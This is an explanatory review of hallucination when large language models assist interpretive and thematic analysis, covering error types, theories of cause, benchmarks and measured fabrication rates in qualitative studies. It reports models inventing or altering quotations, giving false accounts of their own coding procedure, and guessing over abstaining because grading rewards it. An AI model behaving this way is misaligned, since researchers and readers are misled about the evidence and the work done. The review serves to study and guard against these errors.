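# Hallucination when large language models are used for interpretive analysis: causes, concealment by the interface, and validation

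## What interpretive analysis is, and what counts as a hallucination in it

In interpretive analysis, researchers read, label and group passages to work out what texts or people's accounts mean. They usually work with interview transcripts, open-ended survey answers and documents. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers have given part of this work to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce likely continuations of a user's input.

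In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) gave five published health datasets to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copilot returned each analysis in one to two minutes, although some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. Most of the outputs contained quotations that the team could not find in the data. This is commonly called hallucination. In interpretive analysis, the term covers any plausible model output about the material that the material contradicts or does not support, including labels and findings as well as quotations.

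### From transcript to theme

The researcher records and transcribes interviews, then reads the transcripts, often several times. The researcher then codes the transcripts by marking passages and attaching a code to each, a short label for what the passage conveys. Related codes are grouped into themes, which are broader patterns of meaning. The published paper presents the themes as its findings, with quotations as evidence.

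*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a study of how software engineers learn to deal with people. One engineer said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 proposed the code "Recognition of false empathy", which was grouped with codes about toxic leadership and missing soft skills under the theme "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models". The engineer only complained about a manager; the theme adds the inference that engineers learn from bad managers. The method is meant to produce such inferences. *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (Beltoft and Galke, 2025) describes qualitative research as a study of how people understand their own realities, which isn't expected to arrive at a single objective truth. A finding can therefore go well beyond any participant's words without being wrong.

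In deductive coding, researchers start with a fixed list of codes, usually defined in a codebook, and look for passages that fit. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), a model searched 23 interviews on data curation for codes from an earlier study's codebook, such as "Consent Language and Procedures". In inductive coding, researchers develop the codes from the data. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff in computer-security centres, the researchers read four transcripts together to draft a codebook, then revised it as they coded the rest. They ended with 3,822 assigned codes in 48 categories. Reflexive thematic analysis differs most from coding with a fixed list, because the researcher creates the themes and examines their own part in the reading.

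Researchers now use language models at most of these stages, though whether models should interpret at all is still disputed. Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, interviewed twenty qualitative researchers in mid-2024 and found that fourteen were actively exploring models for collecting or analysing data. For analysis, some used models to search transcripts for examples of an idea or to explore the data in conversation. Others used them to suggest codes or to apply codes the researchers had already written. The interviewees mentioned ChatGPT most often and mostly knew it through its chat interface. The alternative is an API, programming access that lets a researcher fix and log each request. Beltoft and Galke note that NVivo and MAXQDA, two established software packages for qualitative work, have added features that summarise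 interviews or suggest codes.

Some teams give the model only a small part of the analysis. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026), the model only proposed initial codes. A researcher went back to the source text line by line, removed codes that departed from what participants meant, added missing ones and built the themes by hand.

### A fictional study

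In an invented study that illustrates the terms, a researcher interviews 24 nurses about their hospital's new shift rota. Nurses 1 to 12 work days, and Nurses 13 to 24 work nights. A model codes the transcripts and produces 2,000 coded segments (passages with a code attached). That is about 83 per interview, a moderate number compared with the median of 147 codes per interview in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The model also proposes themes and returns 300 quotations to illustrate them.

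### Errors about the world and errors about a supplied text

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This answer is true of the real world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that we can call an output a hallucination only after we specify the reference it is checked against and which source takes precedence in a conflict.

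In interpretive analysis, the reference is the supplied text. Suppose Nurse 4 says that the rota began in March, but the hospital introduced it in April. A summary that has her saying April is wrong, even though the rota did begin then, because the researcher asked for her account. The Holmes answer and the April summary both follow the model's prior, which is what its training would make likely without the supplied text. Models also make errors about the world in research, such as citing papers that do not exist. A library catalogue is enough to catch those, but somebody has to go back to the transcript to catch an error about an interview.

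Definitions of hallucination differ over borderline cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word for errors stated with confidence, since hedging at least warns the reader. Only 35% of the papers they audited defined it as a confident or plausible error. Their scheme compares each response with a known correct answer, but themes in interpretive analysis rarely have one.

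Liu and colleagues class a claim as "unknown", not as a hallucination, when the reference provides no way to judge it. That rule suits interview research poorly. If no transcript mentions age and a model reports that most of the 24 nurses are in their thirties, nothing refutes the claim, but readers will assume it came from the interviews. Presenting the claim as a finding is the error, so the definition needs "does not support" as well as "refutes".

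Some researchers would drop the word "hallucination". Vikan, Aryan and colleagues (2025) write "errors" throughout *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* because they reject humanised language for a technical tool. Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, objects in the university's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?* that the word attributes intent, consciousness and understanding to the software. El Ganadi, in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, prefers "AI-induced error". The alternatives have problems too. "Error" covers every sort of mistake, and "confabulation" is a clinical term for patients filling gaps in memory with false stories. The US standards agency NIST, in a passage quoted by the security-standards body HITRUST, reports the complaint that "fabrication" humanises the software just as "hallucination" does.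 Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term, and most of the evidence is published under it.

### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example in the rota study | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | "I feel like a ghost in this hospital" (Nurse 15) | Neither these words nor anything close to them, in any transcript |
| Altered quotation | "Switching back to days is exhausting" (Nurse 15) | "It's the switching back that finishes me" |
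| Wrong speaker | "I never see the same team twice" (Nurse 3, days) | The same sentence, from Nurse 20, who works nights |
| Unsupported code | "Felt consulted", on the passage "They sent a form round before Christmas" | A form, and nothing about how the nurse felt |
| Invented pattern | Night nurses worried about patient safety more than day nurses did | Five nurses in each group who raised it |
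| False account of procedure | "I coded each transcript twice and compared the results" | A log of one pass over each transcript, with no comparison |

Jowsey and colleagues counted a quotation as modified if some words had changed but the message had not, and as fabricated if all or part of it did not exist in the dataset. One of Copilot's fabrications began "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue", which reads more like analysis than speech. The team suspected that Copilot had blended several statements but could not trace the originals. Vikan and colleagues received invented quotations with page and line numbers. Human researchers also alter quotations. Jowsey and colleagues found that a published paper by human researchers had added "cleaning used masks" to a health worker's list of precautions.

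Attributing a quotation to the wrong speaker is an obvious risk when all the transcripts are in one file. For *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, the researchers had to merge their transcripts because Copilot accepted only one upload per chat, so they put a participant heading above each transcript and made about five random checks that quotations came from the right person. In the rota study, attributing Nurse 20's sentence to Nurse 3 would move a piece of evidence from nights to days, and enough such errors would create a false pattern from genuine quotations.

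Unsupported codes are harder to spot, because the passage is real. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, audited a model's codes on emails in which members of a software foundation judged whether projects had succeeded. The model applied some codes in ways that didn't fit their definitions. For example, it tended to apply "Mentor Engagement" where a writer merely mentioned being a mentor. It also mistook some arguments about a criterion for uses of it, coding debates over whether a rule existed as judgements on the project's compliance.

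A model's claims about the procedure it followed can be refuted only with a log of what the researcher sent and what the model returned, not with a transcript. Liu and colleagues give a parallel from software agents, where a claim to have clicked a button that is not on the page counts as a hallucination.

Omission is a related error, but it is not a hallucination because it asserts nothing false. Jowsey and colleagues asked Copilot to document its whole process and got no account of it. In *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices*, ChatGPT's analysis lacked the theme of caregivers who feel a duty to extend life, which the human analysts had identified. Every sentence in such an output may be accurate, so checking them one by one will never reveal what is missing. An omission becomes a hallucination only when the output also claims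 to be complete, for example by stating that the listed concerns are all the concerns the nurses raised.

### When competent readers differ

Two competent people will code the same interviews differently, so a model's disagreement with a human is weak evidence that the model is wrong. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* omits a score for agreement between coders on the ground that coding is interpretation and does not aim at consensus. Vikan and colleagues likewise hold that reflexive thematic analysis has no single right result.

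When a model and human coders disagree, the humans are sometimes the ones in error. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) includes a review of cases in which a model had applied a code and the human coders had not. The human coding strayed from the code's stated definition in 66% of these cases in a Reddit dataset and 96% in a dataset on sustainability. The tool's developers did the review themselves, so the figures call for some caution, but human error is a real possibility in such disagreements.

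Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, tried to measure how often a model and a human give different answers that are both justifiable. They compared model and human answers to 17 questions about each of 187 published papers. The answers disagreed in 769 of 3,179 pairs, and in 330 of those (10.3% of all pairs) both were complete and justifiable. The figure is rough because another model helped to judge the answers against the papers. Interviews probably allow more than one justifiable reading more often than published papers do, since authors mostly state their aims and results outright and interviewees are often less explicit.

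Asking whether someone with the transcripts could show a claim to be false or unsupported is a better test for hallucination than agreement. For a claim about procedure, the test uses the log instead of the transcripts.

Some claims can be proved false by checking the transcripts. If a model's output claims that nine of the 12 night nurses called handovers unsafe, and a colleague reads the 12 transcripts and finds three who did, the count is wrong under any theory of interpretation.

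Other cases depend on what the claim was. Nurse 18 says, "It's fine, you get used to anything," and the model attaches the code "accepts the rota". Her first two words support the code, but the rest sounds more like resignation, and the transcript doesn't record the tone of voice that might settle it (the model that Vikan and colleagues tried misread an ironic remark in the same way). The passage supports the code if the codebook defines acceptance as putting up with the rota, but not if the definition requires approval. Without a definition, the test is inconclusive, and the researcher needs to fix the codebook before blaming the model. This problem is common. In the Reddit dataset, 80% of the cases where only the model had applied a code involved codes without a specific definition.

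Now suppose the researcher groups forty segments about changing teams and short notice under the theme "loss of belonging", and the model groups them under "loss of control". Real passages support both themes, and the transcripts can't be used to refute either. The model's theme is therefore a legitimate rival reading, though the researcher may still reject it as shallow or badly argued. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine but the central causal claim merely repeats another scholar's and ignores the counterevidence. Jing argues that "hallucination" is the wrong name for that defect. "Loss of control" could have the same defect if it rested on forty accurate quotations but left out the nurses who had asked for the new rota.

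## How a language model comes to say plausible things that the text does not support

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far, including the researcher's instructions, the transcripts and its own output, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

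Suppose the researcher in the rota study asks for a quotation from Nurse 15 about isolation on nights, a subject Nurse 15 never raised. The output begins "Nurse 15 described feeling cut off" and then opens a quotation mark. Nearly all the probability is now on words that a nurse might say to an interviewer. The model produces "I", then "feel", then "like", and after a few more tokens the sentence reads "I feel like a ghost in this hospital". Each token is a reasonable continuation of the text before it, but no step compares the finished sentence with the transcript. The transcript influences the probabilities, which is why the sentence mentions a hospital, but the model does not look anything up in it. The model is also unlikely to stop and say that it has no quotation, since writers rarely do that after opening a quotation mark.

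*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors, traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. In post-training, they turn the result into an assistant that answers questions. The paper rejects the idea that generating text word by word causes the errors, because people also produce one word at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

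### Why correct training text still leads to errors

The argument about pretraining begins with a task that looks easier than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Build a test from equal parts of valid statements, drawn from the training text, and errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test. We count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which does badly on the test must also write errors:

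error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements it labels wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the share of training text that the model places above the threshold and the share of its own output that lies there. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with such a gap could fit the training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

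The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. Each false statement above the threshold makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice that share. The model hardly ever generates a given true statement below the threshold. However, a calibrated model must still place about as much of its output below the threshold as the training text does, and almost all the other statements there are false.

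For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a well-calibrated model mislabels 20% of birthday statements, it must give a wrong birthday at least 39% of the time (2 × 0.20 − 2/364).

A model mislabels fewer statements when there is a pattern to learn. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can only memorise them. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once so far to estimate the probability that the next item would be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.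 Models seldom get country capitals wrong, which appear many times in the training text.

The result holds in a simplified world where every answer is random and unrelated to the others. Kalai and colleagues concede that it does not easily explain invented references. Publications are usually mentioned in many places, so the bound predicts few errors, yet models have often made up references. Their suggested explanation is that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

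### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it leaves others in place because developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

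Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the question and to charge t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the rule reverses the incentive:

| Grading | Expected score from guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
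|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = +0.6 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.75, penalty 3 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 |

At exactly 75% confidence the two choices come out equal, and above that guessing pays.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a safeguard that generated two answers and abstained unless the two agreed. It cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. But when each error was penalized by one point, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The models also abstained more often when the question stated a higher threshold, though not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. An instruction such as "write 'not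 in the transcripts' if you find no evidence" is therefore worth giving, but a researcher can't assume that the model will follow it whenever it should.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends largely on how one counts a refusal. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that it is inevitable by constructing, for any list of models that a computer could enumerate, a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one input. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that it is not inevitable, since a model can abstain. The proof counts every mismatch as a hallucination, while OpenAI treats "I don't know" as a valid answer. We can't estimate from either argument how often a model will misreport an interview.

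### What carries over to a supplied text

The argument from facts seen once does not apply directly here, because it concerns facts that a model has to recall. Nurse 15's words appear nowhere in the training data, but they are in the prompt, and a model can learn to repeat what its prompt contains. If the software never passes Nurse 15's transcript to the model, the argument does apply, because her words, like a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that the model could have learned.

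The bound on the error rate has a version that includes prompts, so in principle it covers documents too. A model that can't separate supported from unsupported statements about a transcript will write unsupported ones. The bound is much tighter for quotations than for themes because it weakens as |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid to erroneous responses, grows. A transcript contains only a handful of real quotations on a given subject but allows countless plausible inventions, so the ratio is close to zero. Themes allow many defensible answers, so the ratio is larger and the guaranteed minimum error rate is much lower. The theorem describes pretrained models tested on the kind of prompt they were trained on. Nurse interviews followed by coding instructions are probably uncommon in training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when prompts differ from those in training.

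The argument about grading applies best to interpretive analysis. A request for three quotations per theme is like an exam question that gives no marks for two. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that adding a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing.

A model can't always give the right answer when it is in the prompt, either. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Counting how many nurses raised a concern is similar, since the answer is in the text but the model has to tally it.

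### When the prior overrides the prompt

A model can also follow its prior even when the prompt contains evidence against it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this in July 2026 on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They wrote 500 everyday questions in which a condition in the prompt determined the answer but a familiar association suggested a different one. In one, payroll scans receipts, a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, and the user asks what to submit to payroll. A copy is enough, but one of the models chose the original. DeepSeek got 36.4% of the questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%.

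Hu and colleagues' other test was more reassuring for document work. It used 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, each with one added fact that ruled out one of the pair. When the models were given only the two names and had to recall the rest, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Missing knowledge explained only some of these errors. Claude, at its low reasoning setting, correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts in 61% of the cases it got wrong. When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, errors fell to zero in six of the eight configurations and to 3.4% in the worst.

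The two results are compatible. In the profile test, the model only has to match a deciding fact stated in the text. In the everyday questions, it has to infer what a stated condition implies, despite a habitual tendency to answer otherwise. Checking whether Nurse 9 mentioned childcare resembles the profile test, but much of coding is closer to the everyday questions. Suppose Nurse 22 says that nights suit her because she can take her children to school. Because writing about night shifts focuses on fatigue and strained families, a model could easily code the passage as "disrupted family life". A strong enough prior can even produce stereotyped differences between groups whose data are identical.

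Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which a prompt activates two competing associations, and the odds of the wrong answer rise with how much more often the wrong association occurred in training than the right one. The main theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A more general version allows the prompt some limited influence and finds that a large enough imbalance in training still outweighs it. Nobody outside the companies can check the training frequencies, so the experiments show the behaviour but don't establish its cause. Every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the better known of the two, so the bias is not simply towards famous names. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to induce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often priors override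 evidence in ordinary use.

### When the text contains no answer

Researchers often ask a model about things that nobody said in the transcript. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) studied what happens inside a model when it is asked such a question. They used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three collections. In two of them, the unanswerable questions were paired with text that lacked the answer or part of the evidence for it. The third consisted of general questions with no definite answer.

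Before a model writes its first token, it gives every candidate token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I don't know". A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They also leaned towards refusing 32% of the questions that did have an answer, so just making them more cautious would have led them to refuse many more answerable questions.

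The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, even when it stayed positive. The model's internal activity therefore contained information that the answer was missing, but this often failed to change the output. To find out why, the team attached an adjustable gate to each component of the networks and found that only a small share mattered, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour refusing acted mostly near the end, often too weakly to reverse the result. Mistaken refusals almost disappeared when the team multiplied the output of the answering components by ten, but many unsupported answers remained even when it multiplied the output of the refusing components by as much as 1,000.

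A small classifier that reads these components improved the accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse by 12.2 percentage points. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, so a researcher who works through a chat page or a commercial API can't use it. The models tested are also small by current standards, and the study leaves out wrong answers to questions that the text does answer. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that a model answers confidently because it has no internal signal that the evidence is missing.

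### Causes specific to document work

When a researcher uploads 24 transcripts, some tools pass only part of the text to the model. Software may cut off a long file, or it may split the documents into blocks and give the model only those that best match the question, which is a form of retrieval-augmented generation. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses this second method in a program that checks models' claims against sources and keeps about 1,500 words of text for each claim. If the rota interviews average 8,000 words, they total 192,000, and such a program would pass on less than 1% of the text. That may be enough to check one statement, but it cannot show how many nurses felt isolated, and it favours nurses who happened to use the words in the question. The researcher may not notice that text is missing, because a model writes about a fragment as fluently as about the whole.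 Partial reading is one possible reason why Copilot relied on the opening pages in Jowsey and colleagues' study.

Even when all the text fits into the context window, the model may use it unevenly. Mohsin and colleagues (2025), discussing windows of 128,000 tokens, review evidence that the usable length falls well below the advertised one. One reason is that long texts are rarer in training, so models are trained less on material far into the input. Another is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights have to add up to one, so every added page shares that total with the rest, and a single remark in the fourteenth interview can end up with very little. Newer models handle long inputs better, but their attention weights are still shared across the input.

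Putting many steps into one request adds further errors. "Read the interviews, code them, group the codes into themes, compare day and night nurses and pick quotations" is five tasks, and the model bases the later ones partly on what it has already written. If it wrongly codes Nurse 22 as unhappy with nights, it repeats the mistake in the comparison and picks a quotation to fit. If each step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 77% of the time. Fan and colleagues observed a similar build-up in conversations, where hallucinations became more frequent in later turns as early errors spread. A single large request also makes the model more likely to state a total without listing the cases behind it, skipping the kind of written working that let DeepSeek-R1 count letters correctly.

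A language model can misquote a transcript because it has no copy-and-paste function unless the software around it supplies one. It generates the quotation one token at a time, strongly influenced by the transcript. Models have internal components that reproduce earlier text, and most short quotations come out right. Speech is harder to reproduce because people leave sentences unfinished and choose odd words, which the model may replace with more usual ones. For example, "It's the switching back that finishes me" can turn into "Switching back to days is exhausting", which is smoother and more like written English. Even a model that gets almost every word right can alter many quotations, because the chance of an error grows with the length of the passage. If a model had a hypothetical 99.5% chance of reproducing each word correctly, a 25-word quotation would survive intact 88% of the time,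 and about 35 of the rota study's 300 quotations would contain a change.

The model produces an account of its own work in the same way as the rest of its output. When the researcher asks how it coded the interviews, the model continues the conversation so far, which contains what it wrote but not the computation that produced it. The most likely answer to a question about method resembles a methods section, with steps such as repeated reading, double coding and comparison of the results. The model can describe earlier steps correctly if they are visible in the conversation, and software that runs searches or scripts for it may keep a log of them. The model's summary of that log needs checking like any other summary.

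### Where current models stand

Two well-known benchmarks publish a "hallucination rate", and they mean different things by it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out to measure whether models recall facts and whether they abstain when they can't. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the current version, which has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, so a model must answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

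incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers.

Around the beginning of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, Carbon's net score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

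A model can know more and still have a much higher hallucination rate. In its November 2026 article on OpenAI's latest models, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on accuracy. For a model that got 65% of the questions right, a rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to about 21% of all questions. The company's overall index now rewards abstention, as Kalai and colleagues wanted, but accuracy on these questions still makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate only 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

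HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has a different denominator. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research, medicine and programming, and another model adds follow-up questions to make a conversation. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, where the checking program judges each response as a whole, the rate is

hallucinated claims / claims that the program could extract and verify

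A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist or does not support it. In one example from the paper, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. This error is close to a code that the text does not support. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, at about 30%, compared with about 60% for the same model without search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Those models are several releases old, so the figures are weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. The checking program agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

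Neither rate measures how faithfully a model will report a transcript. AA-Omniscience supplies no source text. Fan and colleagues left out tests of fidelity to supplied documents because such tests partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only those documents. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but an interview study needs a model that obeys that instruction.

Older scores show how far a model's ability to recall facts can diverge from its ability to answer from a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists results for three models. On questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On answers grounded in a supplied document, the same models scored 69.0%, 69.6% and 62.1%. The gap between best and worst fell from 46 points to less than eight, and GPT-5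 moved slightly ahead of Gemini. Although failing to recall a fact is a different problem from failing to find a passage, AA-Omniscience is somewhat relevant to interview research when the transcripts don't answer a question, because it measures how often a model guesses when it should decline.

Benchmarks that supply the document come closer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes rankings that the company Vectara has kept since 2023 and reports that models still often add unsupported or contradictory material when they have the relevant text. GDP.pdf, part of the Artificial Analysis index, sets 100 tasks on long PDF files and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, so a low score may reflect omissions as much as inventions.

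Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, is the closest match to asking a model about something nobody said. It uses 204 questions to test whether a model invents evidence for a metric that does not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never did so, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. These are good results for the leading models, but the test has a clear answer because the metric is either in the document or not. A model has much more room for error when a researcher asks whether the night nurses felt abandoned, because some passage can nearly always be made to look like evidence.

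## How often it happens in qualitative research

Few researchers have counted these errors in real qualitative data, and the rates they report range from zero to 58%, partly because they counted different things. Some checked whether each quotation appeared in the transcripts, while others checked whether a passage supported its code or whether a summary was true. They also used different models and gave them very different amounts of work, so a rate is of little use without the model, the request and the denominator.

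### Invented and altered quotations

The highest rate comes from the Copilot study by Jowsey and colleagues. They looked for health research published before 2022, when authors were unlikely to have used generative AI, and kept the five studies that had released both a thematic analysis and the data behind it. The data ranged from interviews with parents to documents on food-labelling disputes at the World Trade Organization.

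In September 2024 the researchers uploaded each dataset to Copilot and, in a single prompt, asked it to code the data, form four to eight themes, support each theme with quotations and a count of participants, document the process, and report all this within 800 words. They ran the prompt three times per dataset and appraised the first output. To check a quotation, they searched the dataset for the full text and then for fragments as short as three words. They did not report which model Copilot was using.

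On average, Copilot fabricated 57.5% of the quotations in an output, modified 6.5% and got 36% right. The fabrication rate varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points (the article's running text mistakenly gives this as the rate itself). The published means, standard deviations and numbers of themes imply that Copilot fabricated 16 of 16 quotations in one dataset and 7 of 8, 8 of 10, 2 of 10 and 0 of 14 in the others, or 33 of 58 in all. It therefore fabricated most or all of the quotations in three datasets and few or none in the other two. Two months after publication, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, replaced two supporting tables and a supporting figure, including the list of quotations, but announced no change to the rates in the article.

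Copilot also took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of a dataset, and it never gave the number of participants each theme came from. Doing the same in the rota study would mean presenting the start of Nurse 1's interview as the views of 24 nurses.

The team ran the same check on the five papers by human researchers. On average, 79% of their quotations were correct, 6% were modified and 15% were untraceable. The last figure is probably too high, because one group had released only 15 of its 54 interviews and may have quoted from the other 39. Another group had released its full dataset, but some of its quotations weren't in it either. Neither group replied when Jowsey and colleagues wrote to ask.

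De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the Copilot results on the study's design. He argues that the team gave the model far too much text at once, asked for every stage of the analysis in one prompt, and judged the tool on its first answer instead of revising the procedure and trying again.

To show the difference, De Paoli re-analysed one of the five datasets in December 2025. It contains the accounts of 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who work with such parents. Copilot had fabricated seven of the eight quotations it gave from this dataset. De Paoli used GPT-4o through an API, with the randomness setting at zero. Each of the first requests contained one interview and asked only for initial codes, each with a description and a quotation. Later requests merged duplicate codes and grouped the rest into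 themes. This produced 273 codes. He checked 21 of the quotations and traced them all to the data.

De Paoli calls all 21 quotations verbatim, but four contain what he describes as an ellipsis. In his printed example, a practitioner says that there is "never any childcare or school holidays or whatever" and, several words later, mentions something that "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two as "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", without marking the cut. Jowsey and colleagues' definitions would make this a modified quotation, so De Paoli's result is better described as 17 correct, four modified and none fabricated. The human researchers who first analysed the data did better, with 57 of 60 quotations verbatim and three modified. Finding no fabrications among 21 quotations is also compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 13%, which is still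 far below seven in eight.

The re-analysis also dealt with the neglect of later pages. Copilot had produced no themes about the practitioners, but De Paoli analysed their interviews separately and got six. Sending each interview in its own request prevents the model from skipping a whole interview, though it may still cover one unevenly.

Nguyen-Trung and Friese (2026) go further than De Paoli, saying that the Copilot prompt "was never technically feasible" (quoted by Glessmer in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*). The prompt includes an instruction to note recurring ideas, but they argue that the model cannot store notes for later steps. It also specifies four to eight themes but gives no rule for choosing if there are more. In their view, the researchers blamed the tool for failing when the request itself was impossible.

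The point about notes is partly persuasive, since an 800-word limit leaves no room to write out the codes before the themes. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because all 14 quotations from one of the datasets were correct with the same prompt. The amount of text doesn't fully explain the failures either. De Paoli chose the parenting dataset partly because it was compact, and Copilot still invented nearly all the quotations it gave from that dataset.

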